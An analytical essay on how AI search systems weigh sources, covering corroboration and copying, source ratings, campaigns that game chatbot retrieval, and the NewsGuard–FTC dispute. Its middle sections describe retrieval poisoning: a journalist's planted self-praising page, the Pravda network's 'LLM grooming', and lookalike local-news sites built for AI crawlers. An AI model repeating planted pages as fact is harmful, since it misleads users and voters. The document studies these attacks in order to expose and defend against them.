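A source that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Three such sources that reach the same conclusion independently multiply them by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.375, which is more than the better source does alone. If two of them copied the third, they add nothing, and the odds are multiplied by only 1.5.

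Now suppose the better source contradicts the three weaker ones. Its version is 47% likely to be true if the three are independent, but 67% likely if they are copies. A system that ranks pages by rating alone treats both cases the same because it doesn't account for where each report came from.

The calculation needs a real accuracy rate, and ratings don't provide one. A NewsGuard score of 75 doesn't mean an outlet is right 75% of the time, because part of the score is for disclosure. Reading the multiplying formula's weights as probabilities also gives absurd results. A peer-reviewed article would multiply the odds that its claim is true by 19, a blog would leave them unchanged, and a user's post, at 0.40, would count as evidence against its own claim.

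Independence matters even more when a question has many possible answers, because independent sources rarely give the same wrong one. Suppose each source is right 60% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. One report then multiplies the odds of its answer against any single rival by 6, and three independent reports that agree multiply them by 216. Three copies of one report still multiply them by only 6, because copies repeat the original's errors.

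Hwang and colleagues built a system that combines source ratings with agreement among sources. It generates an answer from each source separately, then takes a vote in which sources rated more reliable count for more. In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, and one with 0.89 gave November 2017. A simple majority would have chosen 2018, but the weighted vote chose 2017, which was correct.

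The system estimates these reliabilities without human fact-checkers. It starts by giving every source an equal vote on a set of test questions, then scores each source by how often it agrees with the winning answers, adjusts the votes and repeats. In a test on two politicians and a social media account, which used Google News to check their statements, the estimates came close to the fact-checkers' verdicts. One politician scored 0.175 against a true figure of 0.165, and the other scored 0.539 against 0.606.

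Scoring sources by agreement works only if they don't copy one another, and on the web they copy constantly. Dozens of newspapers may run the same wire story. Each copy would count as independent confirmation of the story and raise the estimated reliability of every outlet that ran it. People also plant copies on purpose, but ordinary republishing is enough to cause the problem.

Many models mistakenly give more weight to repeated text than to the number of people behind it when they read several reports at once. In *Whose Facts Win?*, models that had favoured a government source over social media switched to the social media claim when two accounts made it in separate tables, or when one account's table appeared twice. They kept favouring the government's claim when a single table named both accounts.

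*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) used news reports about invented people to test whether it helps to warn models that reports are copies. Two small models accepted far more false claims when they saw three reports instead of one, and ignored a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, which barely responded to a source's track record, changed its choices by 75 points when a second report had its own evidence instead of relying on the first report's.

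Removing the copies before the model reads anything, or counting them as one source, is safer. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several remedies, including deduplication and a discount for overlapping material. It also found that telling a model to discount copies can make the model discount reports that aren't copies. The system also needs reliable information about where each report came from. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claim about provenance changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing authenticates the claim, so the system shouldn't rely on a page's own claim to be independent.

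Software can easily find exact copies, but detecting that two differently worded articles rely on the same press release is much harder. In the experiments on copied news, the researchers supplied that information themselves. Until systems can work it out, they will weigh claims most reliably when articles name their witnesses and documents.

### When a rating should count

A rating is most useful when a system has little other evidence. In the experiment on copied news, the models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had no information to check the claims against. A real system is in a similar position when it handles claims about an obscure local candidate or a story that broke ten minutes ago. If one site reports that Whitlock has resigned and nobody else has covered it, the site's record of inventing stories is probably the best evidence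 available.

Unfortunately, these are often the questions for which no rating exists. A weight of 0.35 for unknown sources treats a missing rating as a bad one, which a system shouldn't do. Rated local papers tend to score well in Europe, so a site the system can identify as a genuine local paper should get a starting weight closer to theirs, and an unfamiliar site with no named owner should get less.

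When the system can read the primary document, such as the council's minutes on Whitlock's vote, it should give that document priority over the source rating. Government pages don't deserve a weight of 0.90 on everything, because a weight based on source type would be the same for the minutes and for a press release in which the council defends its own spending.

The model also has to open the document. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often retrieve relevant evidence but answer from the short snippet in the search results without opening the page. Those answers were more likely to be out of date and to have citations that didn't support them. A developer that wants primary documents to outrank ratings should make the system read those documents in full, at least when sources disagree.

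Independent corroboration should also be able to outweigh a rating. If three modestly rated local outlets each sent a reporter to a council meeting and all three reported that a member abstained, a national story that contradicts them shouldn't prevail just because its publisher has a higher rating. If all three reprinted the same report, that report should count once, and the national paper's better record is a fair reason to prefer its version.

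An outlet's general rating is a weak guide to its expertise on specialist topics. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that Drugs.com is more credible about drugs than about films, but that nobody has reliability scores broken down by subject at scale. Models already make some of these distinctions. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that they chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Estimating reliability from agreement among sources doesn't make up for the missing scores because, as Hwang and colleagues admit, specialist subjects offer few other sources to check against. For medical topics, a hospital's own list of journals is likely to work better than either a news rating or a vote among sources.

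A developer could use ratings only to exclude the few sites that almost every rater condemns, break ties between similar pages and decide which pages the system opens first. After reading those pages, the system should be able to override the order set by the ratings if it finds evidence such as meeting minutes or three separate eyewitness accounts.

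## How outlets and networks game ratings and retrieval

A search system relies on signs that usually go with careful work, such as a named owner, a familiar title or a page that answers the question directly, because it has no direct way to detect whether a newsroom checks its facts. People who want an AI system to cite a weak source can often produce those signs for far less than reporting costs.

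An outlet can meet a rating organisation's formal criteria without improving its journalism. NewsGuard gives a quarter of its points for transparency, and an analyst who sees a writer's name and biography can't easily tell whether the writer exists. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore describes an investigation by The Midas Project into a news site whose AI agents posed as human reporters to get quotes from experts. Real quotes would help such a site look diligent to a rater. The investigation also found what Landymore calls circumstantial links between the site and OpenAI.

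Someone can also take over a name people already trust. OPB (2024) reported that somebody had used a southern Oregon newspaper's name for a site filled with other outlets' articles, clumsily rewritten by AI. One journalist had already lost a personal website in a similar way after letting the web address lapse, and couldn't get it back. A rating attached to a web address would pass to whoever took over the address, until someone reviewed the rating.

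Websites that pose as local newspapers exploit people's general trust in local papers. Supporters of both American parties have used them for years. According to The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters*, a company called Metric Media set up as many as 1,200 sites favouring conservative candidates before the 2020 election. Columbia Journalism Review later found that three conservative political committees had paid one network at least $1.6 million in a single election cycle. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 sites on the Democratic side. They had names like the Milwaukee Metro Times and mixed items about local sports teams with attacks on Republicans. Foreign propagandists have copied the idea. In 2024 NewsGuard described a Russian disinformation network of 167 sites posing as local news outlets.

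Many of these sites may have had few readers, which limited the harm. The site in the Midas Project's investigation may also have had few, since people had shared its articles on X only four times, according to Tom's Hardware. But an AI search system can show a lookalike site's pages to anyone who asks a relevant question, even if the site has no audience of its own.

### One false page

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested how easy it is to plant a false claim in AI answers. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that he spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website. The article named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact, but Claude was not.

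Hardly anyone had searched for the subject before, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so the false page had no competition. The test doesn't show that one page could change what a chatbot says about a well-reported subject. But three products treated the page as good evidence even though only Germain, the person it praised, vouched for the claim. They could have attributed the claim to Germain's own website.

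Most candidates for local office have almost as little written about them as competitive eating among journalists does. If Dana Whitlock's campaign published a page calling Whitlock the council's strongest defender of libraries, it might be the only page on the question.

Germain ran the test after getting a tip that people were already doing this all over the internet (Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). Companies, for example, publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first. This often fails to promote the company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83% of the AI answers that cited such lists left out the company that had ranked itself first. Those answers still relied on an advertisement, even if a competitor benefited.

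### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to game retrieval on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it has about 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the Daily Declaration (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network publishes more than 10,000 articles a day and thought the true figure was higher.

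The group suspected that the network's operators were writing for chatbots rather than people. Researchers call this *LLM grooming*, which means flooding the web with material so that language models learn it in training or find it when they search.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their responses. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported that only 5% of responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok repeated false claims, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They found little evidence of grooming and thought chatbots cited the network mainly when a data void left them with nothing better to cite.

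### How the questions produced the difference

NewsGuard based every question on a story it knew the network had promoted. Alyukov and colleagues reused the few examples NewsGuard had published and added their own. They explain in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* that some of their questions were general, such as those about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, while others were very specific, such as those about NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns. Many newspapers have examined the laboratory story, but few have reason to write about a nonexistent base in a small town.

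The mix of questions can greatly change a chatbot's failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails on 40% of questions about stories that only propagandists have covered and on 2% of all others. If 80% of a test's questions are about such stories, the chatbot will fail 32.4% of the time. If only 10% are, it will fail 5.8% of the time. These figures are invented, but the two failure rates are close to the two published results, even though the chatbot is the same in both tests.

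The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to their study, records no references to Pravda sites in the answers. In a later test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in almost a fifth of their answers about the war, and did so more often when the question was slanted (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*).

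The researchers also counted different things. NewsGuard's 33% is how often chatbots repeated the network's stories. It can't show that the network caused the errors, because the network copies everything it publishes from other sources, and a chatbot may have found the story there. The 8% is how often chatbots cited a Pravda site. Since a chatbot may cite a site in order to contradict it, this figure doesn't measure how many readers the network misled.

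Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, references to the network would appear in answers to general questions as well as specific ones. That is a good argument against the claim that the network has corrupted the models as a whole. It's a weaker defence of chatbots, because propagandists can create data voids on purpose. Reporters don't cover events that didn't happen, so searches for a newly invented story return only the false version until somebody rebuts it. Lawfare describes how AI systems can reinforce a false story once it has spread through enough fringe outlets.

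Developers have to clean up their data if the problem lies in training, but if it lies in data voids, accurate articles should help, and there is some evidence that they do. According to NPR, Morgan Wack and other researchers found that having fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

Later results are closer to NewsGuard's when the test questions are more like NewsGuard's. In its July test, NPR asked only about known falsehoods, and about a quarter of the chatbots' answers did not fully debunk them. Wack and NewsGuard have separately found similar failure rates with similar claims. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how often ordinary users get Russian propaganda when they ask their own questions.

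A government with enough control over its press can influence AI answers without fake sites. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers saw the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

### Lookalikes in the 2026 midterms

NewsGuard's September audit, which its analysts published in Politico, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning lookalikes. The chatbots cited at least one partisan lookalike in 48.2% of the 168 answers. Novaknown reports that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text.

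Because the prompts involved those twelve sites, the 48.2% doesn't show how often voters would see lookalikes in everyday use. The lack of warnings is the more worrying result. Of the 81 answers that cited a lookalike, 80 contained no hint of its politics, and that share doesn't depend on how often the sites came up.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although there were six of each. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. If that explains the gap, a political group can get its sites into more answers by publishing more articles.

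Two sites in Alaska show how little readers can learn about a site from its name. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, reported that a group called American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau outlet also had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

NPR found a newer network in October. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes how reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann.

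The Beacon is one of ten supposed local papers that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive House race. They belong to a group of 37 sites identified by VisionHeight, a digital security firm. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), all the sites date from September 15, and 36 of them were registered within eight minutes. NPR couldn't find out who runs them. The House Democrats' campaign committee and JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates the sites promote, denied involvement.

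On October 22 and 23, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. When NPR asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan, ChatGPT cited one of the network's sites every time. This is about the closest real evidence to the invented question about Whitlock. Gemini never cited the network, although it declined to answer seven questions. The network didn't appear on Google's first page of results either. NPR asked each question only once, and the answers might have been different on another day.

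Some of the sites' features seem meant for machines. The sites explicitly admit a long list of AI crawlers, and many of their articles are written as questions and answers. Each site also has a plain-text file that lists its articles for language models, which most websites don't have. None of this is dishonest in itself, and a real newspaper might do the same. Renée DiResta, who studies influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write for chatbots but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive.

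The network would be hard to catch by checking facts, because most of its sites are openly partisan in their writing and link to sources such as congressional voting records. ChatGPT's remark about McCann may have been true in a narrow sense. If somebody publishes 16 articles about one candidate's policies, that candidate's published plans will look more detailed than an opponent's.

### Pages written by AI

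AI makes it much cheaper to fill a site with articles. VisionHeight thinks the network's operator may have used AI, because the articles appeared in large batches. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search tools cite AI-written text. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, whose answers cited 26,266 different pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these pages, and Pangram, an AI-writing detector, classed about 16% of those as AI-written.

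The real share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 sample texts, half written by people and half by AI. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, assuming AI wrote all of them. None of the 200 flagged pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos checked disclosed the use of AI.

The table sets these results beside those from NewsGuard's September audit.

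| System | Election answers citing a partisan lookalike | Cited pages classed as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 7.3% |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude | 50.0% | Not tested |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 14.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | Not tested |
| Grok | 29.2% | Not tested |

ChatGPT did worst on lookalikes and best on AI-written pages, so a system that avoids one kind of weak source won't necessarily avoid another. (ChatGPT's 7.3% is probably a little low, because it seems to include pages whose text the researchers never obtained.)

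An AI-written page can be accurate. The pages Pangram flagged included some from the US National Institutes of Health's archive of research papers, and NPR's *AI-generated articles are permeating major news publications* found AI-written text in established newspapers too. A developer that excluded every flagged page would lose some good sources.

The 25 websites that the tools cited most supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. The rest came from more than 1,700 other sites, and most of the sites involved had only one. A rating organisation can monitor the most popular sites, but it's unlikely to have looked at many of the others.

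### What the developers did

OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can judge for themselves, and that the company acts when people report problems. NPR then ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time, though it no longer always described McCann's plan as the most detailed.

OpenAI's first point would be stronger if the answers gave readers information to judge the sources by. Anthropic likewise told NPR in August that it designs Claude to note when sources "carry a particular viewpoint". In NewsGuard's audit a month later, the seven chatbots included such a note about a lookalike source only once in total.

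Google has done more in public. In May 2026 it extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode (Corbeels, 2026, *Google AI Spam Policy*). But *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on the difficulty of enforcing this at the source. By October, AI Overviews' citations of lists in which companies rank themselves had fallen by 38%, according to the analysis that Rijo reports.

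Google told NPR that its AI features build on its ordinary search ranking, which it has spent years protecting against spam. That may be why Gemini and AI Overviews avoided the Beacon's network. Even so, one of the network's sites appeared above Ballotpedia, an established election reference site, in early October. Google said it had found a policy violation and taken "swift action". Gemini also cited lookalikes in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's audit. Perhaps Google's filters are better at detecting a batch of new sites than an established partisan publication.

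Google says it uses AI to find spam and has updated its spam systems more often this year because there is so much more new content (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*). Google's John Mueller has warned against low-effort tactics for getting into AI answers, saying the systems will eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). A company selling shoes might take that warning seriously, but it matters less to someone whose site only has to last until election day.

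### Published criteria and secret ones

The argument for secrecy is that cheats will imitate whatever a published rule rewards. Even an exposé can help them. VisionHeight's evidence that the 37 sites share an operator includes their registration times, so the next operator probably won't register so many sites at once.

This argument applies mainly to criteria that are easier to fake than to meet. Anyone can write an ownership statement in a few minutes. It is much harder to fake ten years of reports from council meetings, with named residents who remember talking to the reporter. A rater that rewards a long local record could publish that criterion without making its ratings much easier to game, though it would need another way to assess new papers.

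Secrecy also gives limited protection, because people can find out what works by trying it. Google hadn't told Germain how Gemini weighs its sources, but Germain tested it by publishing a page and checking the answers the next day. Someone with 37 sites can learn much more by seeing which ones ChatGPT cites.

Secrecy hides errors from the people who could correct them. NewsGuard didn't publish each chatbot's results in its Pravda audit, citing "the systemic nature of the problem" (Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*), so readers couldn't tell whether a few bad chatbots accounted for most of the 33%. NewsGuard had also published only a few of its questions, so Alyukov and colleagues couldn't repeat the whole audit to find out why their results differed. By contrast, Andreas Sjöstedt of the forensics firm Erebus could gather registration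 data on the 37 sites independently of VisionHeight.

Keeping test questions secret until a test is over is easier to justify. Google said some of its responses to NPR's July questions had already changed. A developer that knew the questions in advance could fix only those answers. Auditors could prevent this by publishing the questions and full answers only after the test.

### Slow lists, fast lists and how many to have

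ChatGPT was citing the Beacon's network by October 22, 37 days after the sites appeared and 12 days before the November 3 election. NewsGuard typically goes months between reviews of a source, and a formal discussion on Wikipedia usually lasts about a month, so a block-list that depended on either could easily have missed the whole campaign. Even Google's spam cycle, which Rijo says has shrunk to 37 days, would take up most of the seven weeks between the sites' appearance and the election.

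A slow allow-list, by contrast, would have kept the Beacon out from the start, because nobody would have had time to approve it. Its weakness is that an approved outlet stays on the list after it changes hands. Outlets should therefore be admitted slowly and suspended quickly. However, a campaign could exploit quick suspensions by sending in false complaints about a critical newspaper the week before a vote. Whoever keeps the list should have to give a reason for a suspension and hear the newspaper's reply within days.

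If every AI system used the same list of trusted sources, cheats would have a single target, and any site that tricked its way onto the list would reach every user. Suppose a list has a 10% chance of admitting a particular lookalike site. With one shared list, there is a 10% chance that all users are exposed. With ten independent lists that serve equal numbers of users, average exposure is still 10%, but the chance that all users are exposed falls to one in ten billion. If the ten lists are checked less carefully and each has a 30% chance of admitting the site, average exposure triples. Using many lists therefore makes total failure less likely, but average exposure falls only if the lists get better at keeping such sites out.

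NPR's test shows the benefit of variety on a small scale. A voter who asked both ChatGPT and Gemini about a race might at least have noticed that only one of them relied on the Beacon.

### Which decider is hardest to game

An organisation that selects its own documents is probably the hardest for outsiders to fool. GOV.UK Chat can't cite the Kalamazoo Beacon because the Beacon isn't among its documents. But it also couldn't tell anyone about a House race in Michigan, and selecting documents doesn't protect against an insider who edits the official pages.

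Rating organisations and panels of ordinary people also have some protection against new sites. A month-old lookalike will usually have no professional rating, and lay raters tend to distrust names they don't know, though this also hurts genuine small papers. Strategic voting by raters did little damage in the experiment by Epstein and colleagues. Wikipedia's editors have less protection against an organised group, since anyone can join their discussions, but the public archive makes it easier to spot such a group afterwards.

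Governments, unlike raters, can require political sites to disclose who pays for them. DiResta said that disclosing the funding would be the ethical course for the Beacon's operators. A law could make disclosure compulsory, although it would be hard to enforce against people nobody can find. A government that chose the trusted sources itself would be hard for a marketer to fool, but it would be tempted to favour outlets that support it.

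The developer is in the best position to catch a new network, because it can compare thousands of sites and act within hours. The evidence from ChatGPT suggests that a developer with this ability doesn't always use it. OpenAI could have treated the Beacon with suspicion without a rating, a secret formula or a fact-check. A system that opened the site's list of articles would have found 16 stories about one candidate, and could have included that in its answer.

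## The NewsGuard dispute: whether a government may act against a source rating

An outlet with a bad rating can also ask the government to act against the rater. NewsGuard alleges that Newsmax, a conservative news channel it rates 20 out of 100, persuaded the government to do so. The resulting lawsuit is about advertising, but AI companies that used source ratings could face the same questions.

According to NewsGuard, Newsmax began a public campaign against the ratings in 2022. Newsmax competes for advertisers with Fox News and the Washington Times, which NewsGuard rates higher, so its lower score could cost it money. Newsmax also lobbied Republicans in Congress, and several House committees opened inquiries. NewsGuard accepts that Newsmax had every right to campaign and lobby, but objects to what government officials did next.

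In November 2024 Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. He called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". The same month Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote on X that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts that might break competition law. In January 2025 President Trump made Carr chairman of the FCC and Ferguson chairman of the FTC.

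### The demand for documents and the merger

On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered almost everything the company had produced since 2018, including its rating methods, finances, reporters' notes and customers' names. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages. It says its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from services for advertisers.

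According to Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, the FTC's staff narrowed the demand in January 2026. They treated 26 of the requests as satisfied and no longer wanted the names of individual subscribers. But they still wanted the names of business customers, and NewsGuard feared the FTC would pressure those customers too.

Meanwhile the FTC was reviewing a merger between Omnicom and Interpublic, the third- and fourth-largest companies that buy advertising space for other businesses. The merged company would be the largest. In June 2025 the FTC proposed to allow the merger if the new company made no agreements to steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints.

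Newsmax complained that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard under this wording, because NewsGuard says it rates journalism and not politics. In a letter, Newsmax asked the FTC to stop Omnicom from using "biased rating organizations". The final order, dated September 26, 2025, defines political viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

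The new wording is probably NewsGuard's best evidence. It extended a rule about politics to cover accuracy as well, after an outlet with a low accuracy rating asked for a change. Ferguson replies that the order doesn't name NewsGuard, applies to every organisation of its kind, and responded to several comments, including one from the British channel GB News.

Some critics doubted that the condition had much to do with the merger. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* argues that the first version did not address far more likely harms to competition.

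### The lawsuit, the settlement and the appeal

NewsGuard sued the FTC in Washington on February 6, 2026. It asked the court to declare the demand and the merger condition unlawful, and to stop the FTC from enforcing them while the case proceeds. In March the FTC rejected NewsGuard's separate request to cancel the demand.

On April 15 the FTC and eight states sued three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, in a Texas federal court, and filed settlements with them the same day. The companies agreed to limits on their use of ratings like NewsGuard's, but the settlements needed a judge's approval. The FTC approved the case 1-0, with its other commissioner recused. Havas, the last of the six big advertising groups, later agreed to similar terms, according to the FTC.

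The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard on April 16, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC told the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its position worse, because more of its potential customers were now under restrictions. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said the company would keep fighting the Omnicom condition, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*.

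Soon afterwards Judge Dabney Friedrich denied a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. Friedrich found that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, harm that a later judgment couldn't put right. The judge did not rule that the FTC had acted lawfully, and NewsGuard may ask again.

NewsGuard appealed immediately. At the October 6 hearing, the appeal judges also asked what kind of harm NewsGuard had suffered, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

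Harm is difficult for NewsGuard to prove. At a hearing in February, its lawyer said it had stopped publishing reports on misinformation in domestic advertisements and now covered only foreign misinformation, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. A month later, the FTC said in its order that NewsGuard hadn't claimed any change in its speech. NewsGuard does still cover some domestic subjects, since its September audit included American partisan sites that chatbots cite. But a company can still be harmed if it loses customers and drops one line of reporting.

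### The FTC's case: a shared rating can be a boycott

The FTC relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A business can normally refuse to deal with anyone, but if competitors agree to refuse together, a publisher that loses one buyer may have no other.

The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the six largest advertising groups made such an agreement, working through two industry bodies from 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", a minimum standard that covered misinformation among other things. In 2023 these groups handled about $81 billion of American media buying, or 52% of the total. The FTC quotes an official of the agencies' trade association as saying that they had to "put competition aside" on safety.

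The FTC says advertisers lost the cheaper and better tools that the agencies would have developed if they had competed, while many conservative publishers lost revenue. The theory is reasonable, because if every large agency uses the same standard and it is wrong about a newspaper, none of them can win business by correcting the mistake. The quotation is good evidence that the agencies cooperated, but it doesn't show how much harm this caused. Dentsu settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so its settlement doesn't establish that they are true.

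NewsGuard's alleged role is small. The complaint lists it among groups that urged the industry to stop funding sites they accused of misinformation, but accuses the agencies of making the agreement. NewsGuard points out that it has less than 0.1% of the market for such advertising tools. That doesn't fully answer the FTC, because even a tiny company could supply the list that larger ones agree to use. But the FTC would need evidence that the agencies had agreed to use NewsGuard's list, not just that some of them had bought it.

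The purpose of a boycott can also matter. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a peaceful boycott by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were demanding racial equality. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it did not protect a boycott by lawyers who refused court appointments until the city paid them more. Ferguson describes the pressure on conservative media as political, which makes it sound more like the Mississippi boycott. The FTC's stronger argument is that the agencies also benefited by avoiding competition, which makes them more like the lawyers.

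### How far the settlements go

The table shows what an advertising agency may do under the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026), in the version the parties filed. An "accuracy rating" here is any rating based on the truth of an outlet's reporting or on an outside body's journalistic standards.

| What the agency does | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Agrees with a rival agency to avoid a publisher because of its news or commentary | No |
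| Uses an accuracy rating by default to place clients' advertisements | No |
| Uses an accuracy rating because a client expressly asks for it | Yes |
| Offers one client's list based on such a rating to another client | No |
| Avoids fraudulent content | Yes |

The ban on agreements with rivals follows from the FTC's theory. The ban on using accuracy ratings by default goes further, because it applies even when an agency acts alone. The FTC could defend it as a precaution, since companies that have coordinated before might do so again through a common supplier of ratings. But a ban on shared decisions would address that risk more directly. Proskauer's *FTC Focus Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk* calls the settlements' terms unusually prescriptive.

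In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), the chairman defended the first Omnicom order by arguing that nobody would have to advertise beside content they disliked and that Omnicom could follow any lawful instruction from a client. The FTC later told the court that the Omnicom conditions and the new settlements were "materially identical". If so, NewsGuard exaggerates when it calls the Omnicom order a blacklist, because a client that wants NewsGuard's ratings can still request them.

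The default still has a large effect, because companies hire advertising agencies partly to avoid choosing among thousands of websites, and many will never ask for a rating. The restriction also applies well beyond NewsGuard. An agency probably couldn't rely by default on a Journalism Trust Initiative certificate either, because the certificate measures whether an outlet follows an outside body's journalistic standards.

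### NewsGuard's case: a rating is an opinion

NewsGuard argues that the First Amendment protects its ratings as it protects a newspaper's editorials. In 2025, a federal court in New York held that the ratings were protected opinion and dismissed a defamation suit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating.

If the First Amendment protects NewsGuard's ratings, the company doesn't have to prove that they are politically fair. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not correct the balance of private expression because it considers that expression biased. Critics could therefore be right that the scores are biased and still have no legal basis for using the FTC to change them.

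NewsGuard's main claim is retaliation. To win, it must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the government did it because of the speech. Ferguson assumes for the sake of argument that some of NewsGuard's work is protected but denies the other two points. He says every such FTC demand costs money and that NewsGuard could have waited for a court to enforce this one. He also points out that the FTC had 17 such demands outstanding, several of them to advertising agencies, which don't rate news.

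The other demands are fair evidence that the FTC had a broader investigation, but they do less to explain why it asked NewsGuard for so much. When Friedrich asked whether any of the others were as "incredibly broad", the FTC's lawyer named only the one to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, and declined to discuss several confidential ones.

NewsGuard also quotes an April 2025 interview in which Ferguson said that regulators "can cost you a lot of money" and that the easiest course is to do as they say. He was speaking about regulators in general, but he said it a month before the demand went out. A court could reasonably take the remark as evidence of how he expected such demands to work.

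### Pressure through other companies

NewsGuard relies on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) in objecting to the Omnicom condition. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused a New York financial regulator of pressing insurers and banks to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others, but may not coerce companies into punishing the speaker on the government's behalf. The Court held only that the NRA's accusation was plausible, because the case hadn't reached trial.

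In *Vullo*, the NRA had to argue that a regulator's letters and private conversations amounted to threats, whereas NewsGuard can point to a written condition that limits what its customers can do with its product. But the FTC has a better excuse than a regulator who merely dislikes a group, because mergers can reduce competition and the FTC is supposed to review them. The outcome may depend on whether the judges think the September wording served competition or Newsmax.

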